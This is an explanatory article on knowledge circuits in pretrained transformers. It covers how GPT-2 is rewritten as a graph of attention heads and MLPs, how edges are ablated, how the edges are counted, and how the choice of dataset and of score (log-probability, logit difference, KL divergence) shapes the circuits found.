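# Knowledge circuits in pretrained transformers: finding the connections a language model needs to recall a fact

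## What a knowledge circuit is and why it was proposed

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that, its proponents think, is enough by itself for the model to complete a fact. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues "The official language of France is" with "French". It learned this fact in training, when a computer adjusted several hundred million numbers until the model became good at predicting the next word of ordinary text. A knowledge circuit is meant to show which of those numbers, and which of the calculations that use them, make "French" the next word.

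*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge circuit" for a set of connected components that together produce the right word when a language model recalls a fact. Earlier work had mostly looked instead for the particular place where a model stores a fact.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is an estimated probability, for each token in its vocabulary, that the token comes next.

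The calculation starts from a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for each token of the prompt and, in GPT-2, adds another vector for the token's position. These vectors then go through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer calculates an update from the vectors and adds it to them rather than replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

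Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP. A head moves information between token positions. At the final "is" of the French prompt, a head computes a weight for each token up to that point, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". If "France" gets most of the weight, researchers say the head attends to "France".

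The MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Because an MLP has no access to other positions, only attention can carry information from "France" to the end of the sentence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for current models, though many of these have an extra matrix in the MLP and treat position differently.

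After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the same stream, researchers can estimate how much each one contributed to the logit of "French".

Researchers usually write a fact as a knowledge triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. In much of this literature, a model "knows" a fact if it predicts the object correctly. This is a weak sense of "knows", and part of the later dispute depends on it.

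### Facts in the MLPs

About two thirds of a transformer's weights are in its MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what they are for. Without some small constants, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are the two matrices and f is the non-linear function. Each row of K is a "key", and the matching row of V is its "value". When x lines up well with a key, the corresponding neuron has a large activation and the MLP adds a large multiple of the value to the residual stream. The layer then resembles a memory in which a pattern in the text retrieves a stored vector.

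To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's fragments. One first-layer key responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one last-layer key responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next token of its key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but far below what a lookup table would achieve. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. The key-value interpretation is nevertheless still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts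 from the same equation.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) moved from text patterns to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, using 27,738 facts such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). For each neuron, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They called the neurons that scored high across many wordings of the same fact its "knowledge neurons", and found about four per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

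The figure of four needs some caution, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five. When they switched off a fact's knowledge neurons, the right answer still kept about 70% of its probability on average. These neurons clearly matter for the fact, but they can hardly be the only part of the model that produces it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method, causal tracing, on the largest GPT-2. It needs three runs of the model:

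- The first run is a normal one on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The researchers record every intermediate vector.
- In the second run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model will probably miss the answer.
- In the third run they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one layer and one token position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

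Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers supply what the model has memorised about a subject, and that attention later copies it to the last token. They then changed individual facts in the model by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer, a method called ROME, and took its success as support for this explanation.

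### Why one location seemed too simple

That last inference did not hold up well. If causal tracing shows where a fact is, edits should work best where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 percentage points. So an edit can work where tracing does not find the fact. This does not refute the tracing results, but it means a successful edit is not good evidence that the fact was there before the edit.

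Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, challenged the knowledge neuron thesis by running the search of Dai and colleagues on grammar instead of facts. In BERT, the search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". That is about as few neurons as it had found for facts, and they were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The search seems to find neurons that track which words tend to occur together, with facts as one case among several.

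These neurons also did not determine the output, since suppressing them reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, an earlier evaluation of the same technique had found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset. Causal tracing did no better in their experiments, where the division between an early MLP stage and a late attention stage disappeared for grammar and for many facts.

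Niu and colleagues concluded that the knowledge neuron view is "at best, an oversimplification", and that MLPs hold patterns of token use that do not amount to knowledge. Whether one accepts the second claim depends on how strictly one defines knowledge. The first is harder to reject, because a handful of neurons does not account for the answer, and an explanation has to include attention and the way the components work together. Niu and colleagues recommended studying the whole circuit behind a prediction, but warned that the methods for finding circuits were still ad hoc and that researchers had tried them on only a few tasks.

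### Circuits that copy from the prompt

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit in *Zoom In* as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and is often a single neuron. In the image model InceptionV1, they traced how a curve detector draws on simpler detectors for lines and curves in earlier layers, and how the network detects a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

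Elhage and colleagues applied this programme to transformers, beginning with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They reported much less success in understanding MLPs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then described a circuit in a complete language model, GPT-2 small. The circuit's nodes were attention heads, which are coarser units than the features of Olah and colleagues. The task, which they called indirect object identification, was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

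The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

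In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium short lists of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important attention heads for this task, 25 also belonged to the model's circuit for indirect object identification. This suggests that different tasks can share components, but both of these tasks require the model to choose a word already in the prompt.

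The word "French" does not appear in "The official language of France is", so the model has to get it from its weights. Attention heads that only copy tokens cannot supply it. MLPs therefore seem to matter more here, based on evidence from causal tracing, but the early language-model circuits revealed little about them. Wang and colleagues did not include MLPs in their circuit. They found that removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task. They left further study of the MLPs for later.

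### The proposal of Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They studied stored facts, but looked for a circuit that could contain attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, rather than for a single location. Formally, a circuit is a pair C = ⟨N, E⟩, where N is a set of nodes and E is a set of edges. A node can be the input embedding, an attention head, an MLP or the output. An edge is what one node contributes to the input of a later one through the residual stream. The knowledge circuit for a triple consists of the nodes and edges that are essential for predicting the object from the subject and the relation.

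An edge counts as essential and stays in the circuit if cutting it lowers the probability of the right answer by more than a chosen threshold, so the size of the circuit depends on that threshold. This test shows only that the model does worse without the edge. A separate experiment is needed to show that the remaining edges are enough on their own. The definition is for a single triple, but the circuits that Yao and colleagues evaluated cover whole relations, such as countries and their languages.

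To find a knowledge circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph of nodes and edges. They choose facts that the model already gets right and a score for how well it predicts them. They then go through the edges one at a time, replace what each carries with zero (an ablation), and permanently remove the edge if the score hardly changes. They run the remaining graph by itself on other facts of the same kind, and finally examine what its heads and MLPs do.

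In the French example, Yao and colleagues used this to find attention heads that bring information from "France" and "language" to the end of the prompt, and an MLP after which "French" is the top-ranked token.

The first experiments were mostly on GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which were five years old by then and have fewer than a billion parameters each. Some preliminary work used TinyLLaMA, which has about 1.1 billion. Other models may not recall facts in the same way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that early MLPs play a key role in factual recall in GPT-type models, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen depend more on attention.

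## Writing a transformer as a graph of heads and MLPs

Researchers need a list of a model's connections before they can cut them, and GPT-2's code does not contain one. In the code, each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it. This description links each layer only to its immediate neighbours, so it includes no direct connection from a head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 17.

### The residual rewrite

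Because the stream is a sum, though, researchers can split it back into its terms. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, call this a "residual rewrite", and Yao and colleagues build their graph in the same way. Let x be the input embedding, a(l, j) the output of head j in layer l, m(l) the output of that layer's MLP, and r(l) the stream after layer l. In a model with H heads per layer,

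r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l, 1) + … + a(l, H) + m(l), with r(0) = x

The same equation gives r(l−1) in terms of r(l−2), and so on down to x. Write b(k) for everything that layer k adds, which is a(k, 1) + … + a(k, H) + m(k). In a model with L layers, the inputs are then:

- for every head in layer l: x + b(1) + … + b(l−1)
- for the MLP in layer l: x + b(1) + … + b(l−1) + a(l, 1) + … + a(l, H)
- for the output: x + b(1) + … + b(L)

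All the heads in a layer start from the same sum, before any of them has added to it, so they cannot feed each other. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after the heads and receives their outputs too. (Yao and colleagues' printed formula for the MLP mixes up its indices. The version here follows Li and colleagues.)

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns these sums into a graph by drawing one edge from a to f and another from b to f wherever a component computes f(a + b). A model with one layer, two heads and an MLP then has nine edges. Four leave the embedding (to the two heads, the MLP and the output), two leave each head (to the MLP and the output), and one runs from the MLP to the output.

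Writing the model as a graph does not change what it calculates, but this graph is not the only correct description. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), whose software Yao and colleagues used, note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a graph has to match the model's calculation, but that this does not determine which connections count as direct. Wang and colleagues counted one head's influence on another as direct if it did not pass through a third head. They let the MLPs in between recalculate, so some of their direct connections would be chains of two or more edges in a graph with MLP nodes.

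One can also treat every complete route from input to output separately. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do this by copying a node once for each place its output goes. With two components in sequence, f and g, the output is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). This contains x four times, and each copy starts its own path. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP, every layer multiplies the number by 17 × 2 = 34, giving about 6 × 10³⁶ paths. Edges are a compromise, because they distinguish the routes out of a component and are few enough to test.

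### Cutting one edge

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a formula for running a model with some of its edges cut. For an edge from node u to node v, let i be 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. Let z be u's output and z′ the value that replaces it. Then

input to v = the sum of i·z + (1 − i)·z′ over all edges into v

Yao and colleagues set z′ to zero, while others use an average or a value from another prompt. The value z comes from the current run, not from a normal run of the model, so if an earlier cut has changed what u receives, z passes that change on.

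For example, suppose that vectors have only two numbers. The embedding is (1, 0) and a single head outputs (0, 2), so the MLP receives (1, 2). Suppose also that the MLP copies the second number, if it is positive, into the first place, and so outputs (2, 0). With zero as the replacement, the possible cuts give:

| Intervention | Input to the MLP | Output of the MLP | Input to the output node |
|---|---|---|---|
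| None | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Cut head → MLP | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Cut head → output | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Ablate the whole head | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

When researchers cut the edge from the head to the MLP, the output node still receives (0, 2) directly from the head, a contribution that disappears if they ablate the whole head. If the first number in the last column is the logit of the right answer, ablating the head lowers it from 3 to 1, which shows that the head matters but not how. The edge cuts show that this whole effect goes through the MLP. In the circuit for "French", Yao and colleagues found edges from one head in layer 14 to both the MLP in layer 17 and the output. A list of important heads would not have distinguished these two routes.

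Li and colleagues had another reason to prefer edges. A head or MLP often takes part in several unrelated behaviours, and cutting one edge leaves its other connections intact. They cut 12 edges in GPT-2 small to make its text less toxic. The average toxicity score of its continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.45 to 0.33, while its loss (prediction error) on ordinary web text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. Retraining the model reduced toxicity far more, but did much more damage to its predictions of ordinary text following a toxic passage. Li and colleagues did not try ablating whole components, so the experiment shows that cutting edges can be selective, but not how much it improves on that method.

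The distinction also matters when researchers test a finished circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges, using five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The extra edges raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to do a task may therefore depend on edges that the search discarded.

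Cutting edges also complicates the computation, because the model no longer has a single residual stream and each node may receive a different set of earlier outputs. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) therefore replaces the running sum with a list of all earlier outputs and builds each node's input from that list.

### Counting the edges

In GPT-2 medium each layer adds 17 terms to the stream, 16 from heads and one from the MLP. A head in layer 1 has one incoming edge, from the embedding. A head in layer 2 has 18, and a head in layer 24 has 1 + 23 × 17 = 392. The total is:

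- **Edges into heads:** the number per head rises in equal steps from 1 to 392. One head per layer would have 24 × (1 + 392) / 2 = 4,716 edges, and 16 per layer have 75,456.
- **Edges into MLPs:** each MLP has as many as a head in its layer, plus 16 from the heads of that layer. This makes 4,716 + 24 × 16 = 5,100.
- **Edges into the output:** 1 + 24 × 17 = 409.

Together these are 80,965 edges. Counting pairs of nodes gives the same total. The graph's 410 nodes form 83,845 pairs, and each pair has an edge except the 2,880 pairs of heads in the same layer.

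Researchers commonly give each head three separate inputs, for its query, key and value. In GPT-2 medium, this triples the number of edges into heads to 226,368 and brings the total to 231,877. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same calculation gives 11,611 edges without the split, as Li and colleagues report, and 32,491 with it, as Hanna and colleagues report. GPT-2 medium has 2.6 times as many nodes as GPT-2 small but seven times as many edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

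A circuit's relative size depends on which of these totals is used. Yao and colleagues' circuit for countries and their languages has 329 edges, which is 0.41% of the smaller graph for GPT-2 medium but 0.14% of the larger one. Their paper describes whole heads as nodes, as in the smaller graph. However, Conmy and colleagues report about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, which fits only the split version. The larger total is therefore probably correct for circuits found with Conmy and colleagues' software.

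### Queries, keys and values

A head calculates a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each token. It multiplies the current token's query by each token's key to get its attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what information it moves from them.

Separate query, key and value inputs let researchers distinguish two ways that one head can influence another. For instance, Yao and colleagues suspect that a head in layer 7 that attends to relation words activates the layer-14 head that attends to "France". The edge from the earlier head should go into the later head's query or key if it affects where the later head attends, and into the value if it affects what the later head passes on.

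Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a head's query, key and value inputs can depend on different parts of a model. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They assumed that the value input needs only the embedding of the token the head attends to, which explained 64% of the induction heads' effect. The matching assumption for the query explained only 49%. For the key, they kept the paths through one first-layer head that attends to the previous token, which explained 53%.

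*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) splits the inputs differently. It treats queries and keys as nodes but not values, because the value step is linear and each incoming term passes through it separately. Adding the query and key nodes increases the number of edges from 15 to 23 in a model with two layers and one attention block in each.

Grouped-query attention, used in TinyLLaMA and many other recent models, complicates the graph further because several heads share one set of keys and values, though each has its own queries. Yao and colleagues gave each head its own copy of the shared keys and values so that they could analyse the heads one at a time. The graph therefore treats the copies as separate, although the model calculates the shared keys and values only once.

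The other option is to ablate the shared part, as *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) did with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version has 12 query heads per layer and two sets of keys and values, so each set serves six heads. Ablating one shared set in the first layer reduced accuracy on factual prompts to 1.7%. In Pythia-1.4B, where heads don't share keys or values, 36 heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of the accuracy on facts the model knew.

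Venkatesh attributes this contrast to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. The counts are not quite comparable either, since one ablation in the Qwen model affects six heads. A single first-layer ablation also made the same Qwen model fail at picking out a name from the prompt, which suggests that the ablation breaks something more basic than factual recall.

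### Token positions

In the graph described so far, one edge stands for a connection at every token. Cutting the edge from a layer-14 head to the MLP in layer 17 cuts it at "official" and "France" as well as at the final "is". Causal tracing had suggested that, when a model recalls a fact, MLPs matter most at the subject and attention matters more at the end of the prompt. A graph without positions can't show that difference.

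Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that adding up an edge's scores over all positions can cause. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can score near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. They measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by ranking the edges with and without each error. About 17% of the top 1% of edges changed in each case, compared with about 4% when they changed only the sample of prompts.

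To give each token its own nodes, they also had to add edges between positions. A head at the last token gets a key and a value from every earlier token, and each can be cut separately. They tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-free ones and were about as faithful.

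Prompts of different lengths are the main difficulty, because the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each stretch. "France" and "Burkina Faso" could then share a node despite having different numbers of tokens. A person or a language model has to choose the labels, and the resulting circuits were about equally faithful either way. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) applies a similar approach to Google's Gemma-2 2B, with separate nodes for different types of token.

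### Layer normalisation

The equations above leave out the rescaling that the model applies to the stream before a head or MLP uses it. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while Llama-type models only divide by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole sum, so removing one term changes the size of all the others.

In the two-number example, the MLP's normal input (1, 2) has a root mean square of 1.58, and dividing by it gives (0.63, 1.26). Cutting the edge from the head changes the input to (1, 0), which has a root mean square of 0.71 and becomes (1.41, 0) after division. The embedding's contribution more than doubles, even though its edge is still in place. In a real model, the sum has hundreds of terms, so a single cut usually changes the scaling much less, but circuit discovery removes nearly all of the edges.

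The usual solution is to define edges before normalisation and treat the rescaling as part of the receiving node. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* defines its edges this way, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count the normalisation before a head as part of that head. This keeps the sums exact. The measured effect of cutting an edge then includes the rescaling as well as the loss of the information the edge carried.

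### Inside the MLP

The MLP node is the least satisfying part of the graph for someone who wants to know where a fact is. We can know that the MLP in layer 17 helps to produce "French" without knowing which of its weights are involved, and the same MLP probably contributes to thousands of other facts. In 2026, Makou and colleagues still describe heads and whole MLPs as the typical nodes.

Dividing an MLP into neurons is mathematically easy. Its output is already a sum with one term per neuron, so the residual rewrite works for neurons as it does for heads. But the graph becomes enormous. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP, which gives about 4.6 billion edges between neurons in different layers. The neurons may also be hard to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that a model represents more concepts than it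 has neurons (superposition) and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

The attribution graphs that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 use sparse features as nodes instead. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for a discussion of basketball. Such a graph could show which idea leads to "French", while a knowledge circuit shows only which MLP does.

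Researchers must train the transcoder first, and it reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. A feature graph therefore partly describes a substitute for the model, whereas splitting a layer into heads or an MLP into neurons leaves the model's calculation unchanged. Researchers can make the sum exact again by adding the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's as one more node, but that node is about as hard to interpret as the MLP was.

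## Choosing the facts, the score and the replacement for a cut edge

Before researchers cut any edge, they choose which facts to test, how to score the damage, and what value will replace the one the edge carried. These choices partly determine which edges are included in the circuit, so two groups could study the same fact in the same model and find different circuits.

### The relation dataset

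Yao and colleagues used a dataset that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. It contains about 11,000 subject-object pairs under 47 relations, with prompt templates such as "[subject] plays the". Hernandez and colleagues collected the pairs to test whether a single linear function could turn a model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into its vector for the object, "trumpet". The last column below gives the number of pairs that Yao and colleagues count as correct for GPT-2.

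| Category | Examples of relations | Relations | Pairs | Correct for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | country and language, company and CEO | 26 | 9,696 | 4,721 |
| Commonsense | fruit and inside colour, task and tool | 8 | 374 | 240 |
| Linguistic | adjective and antonym, word and first letter | 6 | 806 | 483 |
| Bias | occupation and gender, name and religion | 7 | 213 | 149 |

Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata and the other 20 from a collection by Meng and colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues compiled the other three categories themselves. The bias category contains stereotypes such as (doctor, gender, man), so "knowledge" here covers anything the model associates with a subject, true or not.

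The relations differ greatly in size. There are 994 pairs of people and their mothers, but only 24 of countries and their languages. The relations seem to be distinct, since *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same dataset and found that an operator made for one relation hardly works on the others.

Hernandez and colleagues put eight solved examples before each question when they counted a model's correct answers. Such examples show the model what kind of answer to give. If a prompt begins with Germany and German, then Spain and Spanish, a language should follow "France". Yao and colleagues wanted to study what the model has stored, so they used zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question.

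They also kept only facts that the model already knows, because a circuit for recalling a fact makes little sense if the model cannot recall it. Their test was Hit@10, which counts an answer as right if it is among the ten most probable next tokens. Their printed formula divides by the size of the vocabulary, but the divisor has to be the number of facts. A lenient test is reasonable for zero-shot prompts, since "The official language of France is" could correctly continue with "the" or "not". But Hit@10 is too lenient for relations with few possible answers. If both "man" and "woman" are among the top ten after a prompt about a doctor, the model passes whichever answer the dataset gives.

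Yao and colleagues then split the facts into two equal sets, a validation set for finding the circuit and a test set for checking whether it works on other facts of the same kind. For countries and languages, each set can have at most 12 facts, so a single fact changes the result by at least eight percentage points.

The test facts apparently did not go through the same filter. GPT-2 medium scores 1.00 on the validation facts about languages, as it must after filtering, but only 0.16 on the test facts. For capital cities, it scores 1.00 on the validation facts and 0.00 on the test facts. The full model therefore fails to recall most of these test facts, even by the lenient standard.

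### One fact or a whole relation

Yao and colleagues define a knowledge circuit for a single triple and illustrate a few, such as one in TinyLLaMA for "The mother tongue of Thierry Mugler is French". Their main table, however, has one circuit for each of 14 relations.

The difference matters because the software of Conmy and colleagues averages the score over all the prompts. Suppose that cutting an edge worsens the score by 0.05 on the prompt about France and has no effect on the prompts about 11 other countries. A search on France alone would keep this edge at any threshold that Yao and colleagues tried, the lowest of which was 0.005. Over all 12 countries the average effect is about 0.004, so the search would cut the edge. An edge that helps with half of the countries and hurts with the other half can also be cut, because its effects cancel in the average.

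A relation's circuit therefore tends to contain the connections that many of its facts share. It can show how the model gets from a country to a language, but is less suited to showing why the answer is French for France and German for Germany. One alternative is to find a circuit for each prompt and then combine them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) keep the components that occur in at least a chosen share of these circuits, which also shows how much the circuits vary.

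### Scoring an edge by the right answer

Yao and colleagues score an edge e by how much the log-probability of the right answer falls without it:

S(e) = log p(answer, full graph) − log p(answer, edge e cut)

The logarithm is the natural one. If the score is below the threshold τ, the search removes the edge. For example, if cutting an edge lowers the probability of "French" from 0.500 to 0.495, then

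S = log(0.500 / 0.495) ≈ 0.01005

The search keeps this edge at τ = 0.01 and cuts it at τ = 0.02. Yao and colleagues tried τ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and for each type of knowledge chose the value that gave a suitable circuit size.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a threshold of 0.01 means a relative loss of about 1%. A fall from 0.0100 to 0.0099 gets the same score as a fall from 0.500 to 0.495. The Hit@10 filter can admit answers with low probabilities, so facts the model barely recalls count as much as facts it recalls firmly.

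Cutting an edge can give a higher score when the model assigns the right answer a low probability. Suppose an edge adds exactly 1 to the logit of the right answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.01, cutting the edge gives S = 0.99. If the probability is 0.99, the same cut gives S = 0.017, which is below the threshold τ = 0.02, so the edge is removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this saturation. Once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability has little room to rise, however much more evidence a component adds.

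The sign of the score has a larger effect on the circuit. If removing an edge raises the probability of "French" from 0.50 to 0.55, then S = log(0.50 / 0.55) ≈ −0.095. A negative score is below any positive threshold, so the search always cuts the edge, even though its effect is more than nine times as large as the first example's. The method selects for a high probability of the right answer rather than similarity to the model. A circuit built this way can outperform the whole model, as several of those found by Yao and colleagues did. They suggest that noise from other components may have been reducing the model's performance, but a search that discards every harmful edge will tend to produce such improvements anyway.

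Components that hurt performance on a task are still part of how a model works. GPT-2 small has two attention heads, called negative name movers, that make the right name less likely in the indirect-object task. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads at any threshold when they maximised a score for the right answer. Some of the resulting subgraphs had a logit difference of more than 15 in favour of the right name, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so they do not describe GPT-2 accurately.

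One possible remedy is to keep every edge whose removal changes the score by more than τ in either direction. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effects for this reason, although they note that signed scores would produce better-performing circuits. Conmy and colleagues found that using absolute changes worked poorly in their step-by-step search, recovering the indirect-object circuit less well than the signed score did. They also tried to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable, with values between 1.5 and 5.0 in a single run.

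### Logit difference and KL divergence

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, for example "French" minus "Spanish". It equals the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities with softmax subtracts the same amount from each.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output with that of the cut graph. If p is the probability the full model gives a token and q is the probability after the cut, then

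KL = the sum of p · log(p / q) over all tokens

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't improve its score by being better than the model.

Suppose the model can answer only "French" (0.50), "Spanish" (0.10) or "the" (0.40). For each of four edges, the table shows the probabilities after that edge is cut and the three resulting scores.

| Edge | French | Spanish | the | S | Fall in logit difference | KL divergence |
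|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0.101 | 0.404 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.550 | 0.090 | 0.360 | −0.095 | −0.201 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.167 |

At τ = 0.01, log-probability keeps A and C, the logit difference keeps A and D, and KL divergence keeps C and D. Edge C supports both languages equally, as a head might if it responds to the words "official language" and promotes languages in general. Cutting C therefore leaves the logit difference unchanged. This is a fault if the aim is to find everything the model needs to output "French", but an advantage if the aim is to find what makes it rank French above Spanish.

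Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because of this selectivity. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when scores disagree. They argue that it suits transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. A component's effect on probability depends much more on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40.

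The logit difference can mislead too. It rises if "French" becomes more likely, but also if "Spanish" becomes less likely, which can happen when the model is damaged in general. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

The choice of score can change where a fact appears to be located. In the largest GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda changed the subject of factual prompts and then restored the original MLP outputs, five layers at a time. Restoring them at the last subject token had 4.33 times as much effect as restoring them at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The special importance of the last subject token, which Meng and colleagues had inferred from causal tracing, is much less obvious with the logit difference.

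Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for automatic searches, calling it the least flawed score they tried. They compared the edges their search found with circuits that people had found by hand, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing. On the indirect-object task, agreement was 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. On a task about completing years, it was 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the task's own score, a difference in probabilities.

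The two recommendations can be reconciled because Zhang and Nanda measured only one component, or a few adjacent layers, at a time. A search that deletes tens of thousands of edges has far more chances to raise a score that rewards good answers by changing the model's behaviour, so a score that penalises any departure from the model's output is safer. The search can still miss harmful edges, however. In the table, KL divergence would keep edge B only at a threshold of about 0.005 or less. Similarly, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers with KL divergence only at very low thresholds, and the circuit then also contained many heads that earlier work had not identified.

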